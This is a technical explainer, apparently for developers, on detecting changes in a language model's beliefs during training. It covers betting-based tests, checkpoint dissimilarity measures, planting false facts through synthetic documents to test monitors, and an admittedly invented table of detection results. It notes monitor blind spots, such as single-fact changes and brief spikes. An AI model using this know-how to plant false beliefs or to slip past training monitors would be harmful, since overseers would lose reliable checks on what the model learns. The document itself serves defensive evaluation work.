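The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference between the models that developers are willing to ignore. If the models differ by no more than ε, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If each prompt multiplied the wealth by 1.01, it would reach 20 after about 300 prompts.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in stages. Even for the versions closest to the originals, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and its false-positive rate stayed below 5%. They set the tolerance by measuring harmless differences. Changing only the sampling settings of a Llama model gave a distance of 0.0038. With that distance as the tolerance, the test still detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

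The same tolerance would cause the test to miss a change in a single belief. Suppose the prompts cover 1,000 facts equally and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's answers about one fact flip completely, the distance is below 0.001, well within the tolerance. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes. The test also needs a reliable scoring program, and its 5% limit applies to one pair of models, not to a whole run of checkpoints.

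A newer betting method doesn't need a score chosen in advance. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the monitor uses the texts or images seen so far to pick a feature that may have changed. It then checks whether the next item has more of that feature than the items in a calibration set collected before monitoring began. It accumulates evidence much as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure does. The guarantee on the average run length is exact only for very large calibration sets, but 30 calibration examples were enough in the paper's experiments.

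In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. A version of the method in which a language model proposes yes-or-no questions soon found the question of whether a review mentions ambience, and it took only slightly longer to detect the change than a detector given the true difference. In another experiment, the method detected an update to software that drafts clinical notes, and the questions it found matched what doctors had noticed, such as less redundant text.

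Zhou and colleagues did not test their method on checkpoints. It would probably raise an alarm at ordinary progress if applied to a model's answers during training, because it has no tolerance setting and every later checkpoint differs from the calibration set. It might be more useful on the training data, where it could help identify what was unusual about the documents in a suspect interval. Zhou and colleagues warn that the feature it identifies may only be correlated with the real cause.

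Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, did compare checkpoints. For each point in Pythia's training, they asked how well an ideal judge could tell whether a short text came from the checkpoints just before it or just after. If p and q are the probabilities of a given text before and after, the measure is

dissimilarity = ½ × sum over all texts of (p − q)² / (p + q),

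which runs from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). With very short prompts such as "I" or "?", and one checkpoint on each side, the measure peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Those peaks included one-checkpoint disturbances, after which the model went back almost to its earlier behaviour. Arnold and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side of the disturbance, a test that works equally well for a belief score. Comparing six checkpoints on each side averaged the disturbances out, at the cost of waiting for six more.

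The timing of the peaks depended on the prompt, so a question about one fact would make the method more specific, but the dissimilarity still wouldn't show what kind of change had occurred. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and that of "Marseille" rises from 0.03 to 0.15, with one other answer taking the remaining probability, the dissimilarity is 0.05. If "Paris" instead falls to 0.30 and "the city of Paris" rises from 0.03 to 0.33, the dissimilarity is 0.17, although the belief is the same.

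### Planting known changes

Developers can test their monitor by planting false facts in a copy of the run. Slocum and colleagues' method for generating the documents is a good starting point. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, then had a language model propose types of document, outline individual ones, write them and revise them. They fine-tuned on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Variety mattered, because training on paraphrases of a single description produced beliefs that generalized less well. For a monitoring trial, developers should add the documents gradually to the normal training data from a chosen step, rather than use a separate fine-tuning set.

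The test result depends on the claim chosen. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four groups, from most to least plausible: events after the model's training data ends, false recent events ("In 2022, Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf"), subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and blatant falsehoods such as the inverse-cube law. The first group contradicts nothing the model has learned, and the model's belief in blatant falsehoods often doesn't survive scrutiny. The middle two groups therefore best imitate the loss of an established belief.

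Exposure should vary from one claim to another. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, models preferred the false answer on only 5–9% of items when a tenth of the examples were false. A monitor should be able to detect a belief weakening before it flips, so the trial needs several doses at or below about 10%. Varying the schedule should also change how the score moves, with a sustained block of documents producing something like a step, a slowly rising dose a ramp, and one short burst a spike. Closely spaced checkpoints would show whether these shapes appear and when the score first moved. Detection delay is best reported both from that point and from the first planted document.

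Some of the planted facts should be true. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing synthetic text. Their synthetic text contained more expressions of surprise than web pages. A monitor that raises alarms for both groups may be reacting to the style of the documents. In another copy of the run, the model could be trained only on a new answer format, to test whether the diagnosis above identifies that change correctly. The people who interpret the alarms shouldn't know which statements received which treatment.

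Developers can measure false alarms in separate trials by repeating the ordinary run with new random seeds and no planted facts. These should not be the same runs used to set the alarm limit. If none of n independent runs has a false alarm, the true share of runs with one could still be about 3/n, so showing that the share is below 5% takes about 60 runs without a false alarm. Few developers could afford that many at full scale, but small models can supply most of the runs, with one or two large ones to check that the noise looks similar.

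### Reporting the results

The counts in the example below are invented, but they are close to what the earlier formulas predict for a two-sided CUSUM chart with k = 0.5, h = 7.1 and independent readings. Each change begins at checkpoint 100 and is counted as missed if the chart raises no alarm within the next 50 checkpoints. Real scores would probably give worse results.

| Planted change | Number | Alarm before the change | Detected | Missed | Median delay in checkpoints |
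|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 2 SD | 30 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 5 |
| Step of 1 SD | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 13 |
| Step of 0.5 SD | 30 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 28 |
| Ramp to 2 SD over 50 checkpoints | 30 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Spike of 2 SD that fades | 30 | 0 | 1 | 29 | – |
| None, over 200 checkpoints | 600 | 30 false alarms | – | – | – |

The overall detection rate is 103 out of 150, or 69%, but it depends on how many changes of each kind the developers planted, so the separate rows are more useful. This monitor would be adequate for lasting shifts of 1 SD or more and almost useless for spikes. Thirty trials per row also leave a good deal of uncertainty, since even 30 detections out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of 88%. The median delay covers only detected changes, so it makes the monitor's performance on 0.5 SD shifts look better than it is.

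If developers adjust the limit or the wordings after seeing such a table, they need to test the revised monitor on new planted facts and with new seeds.
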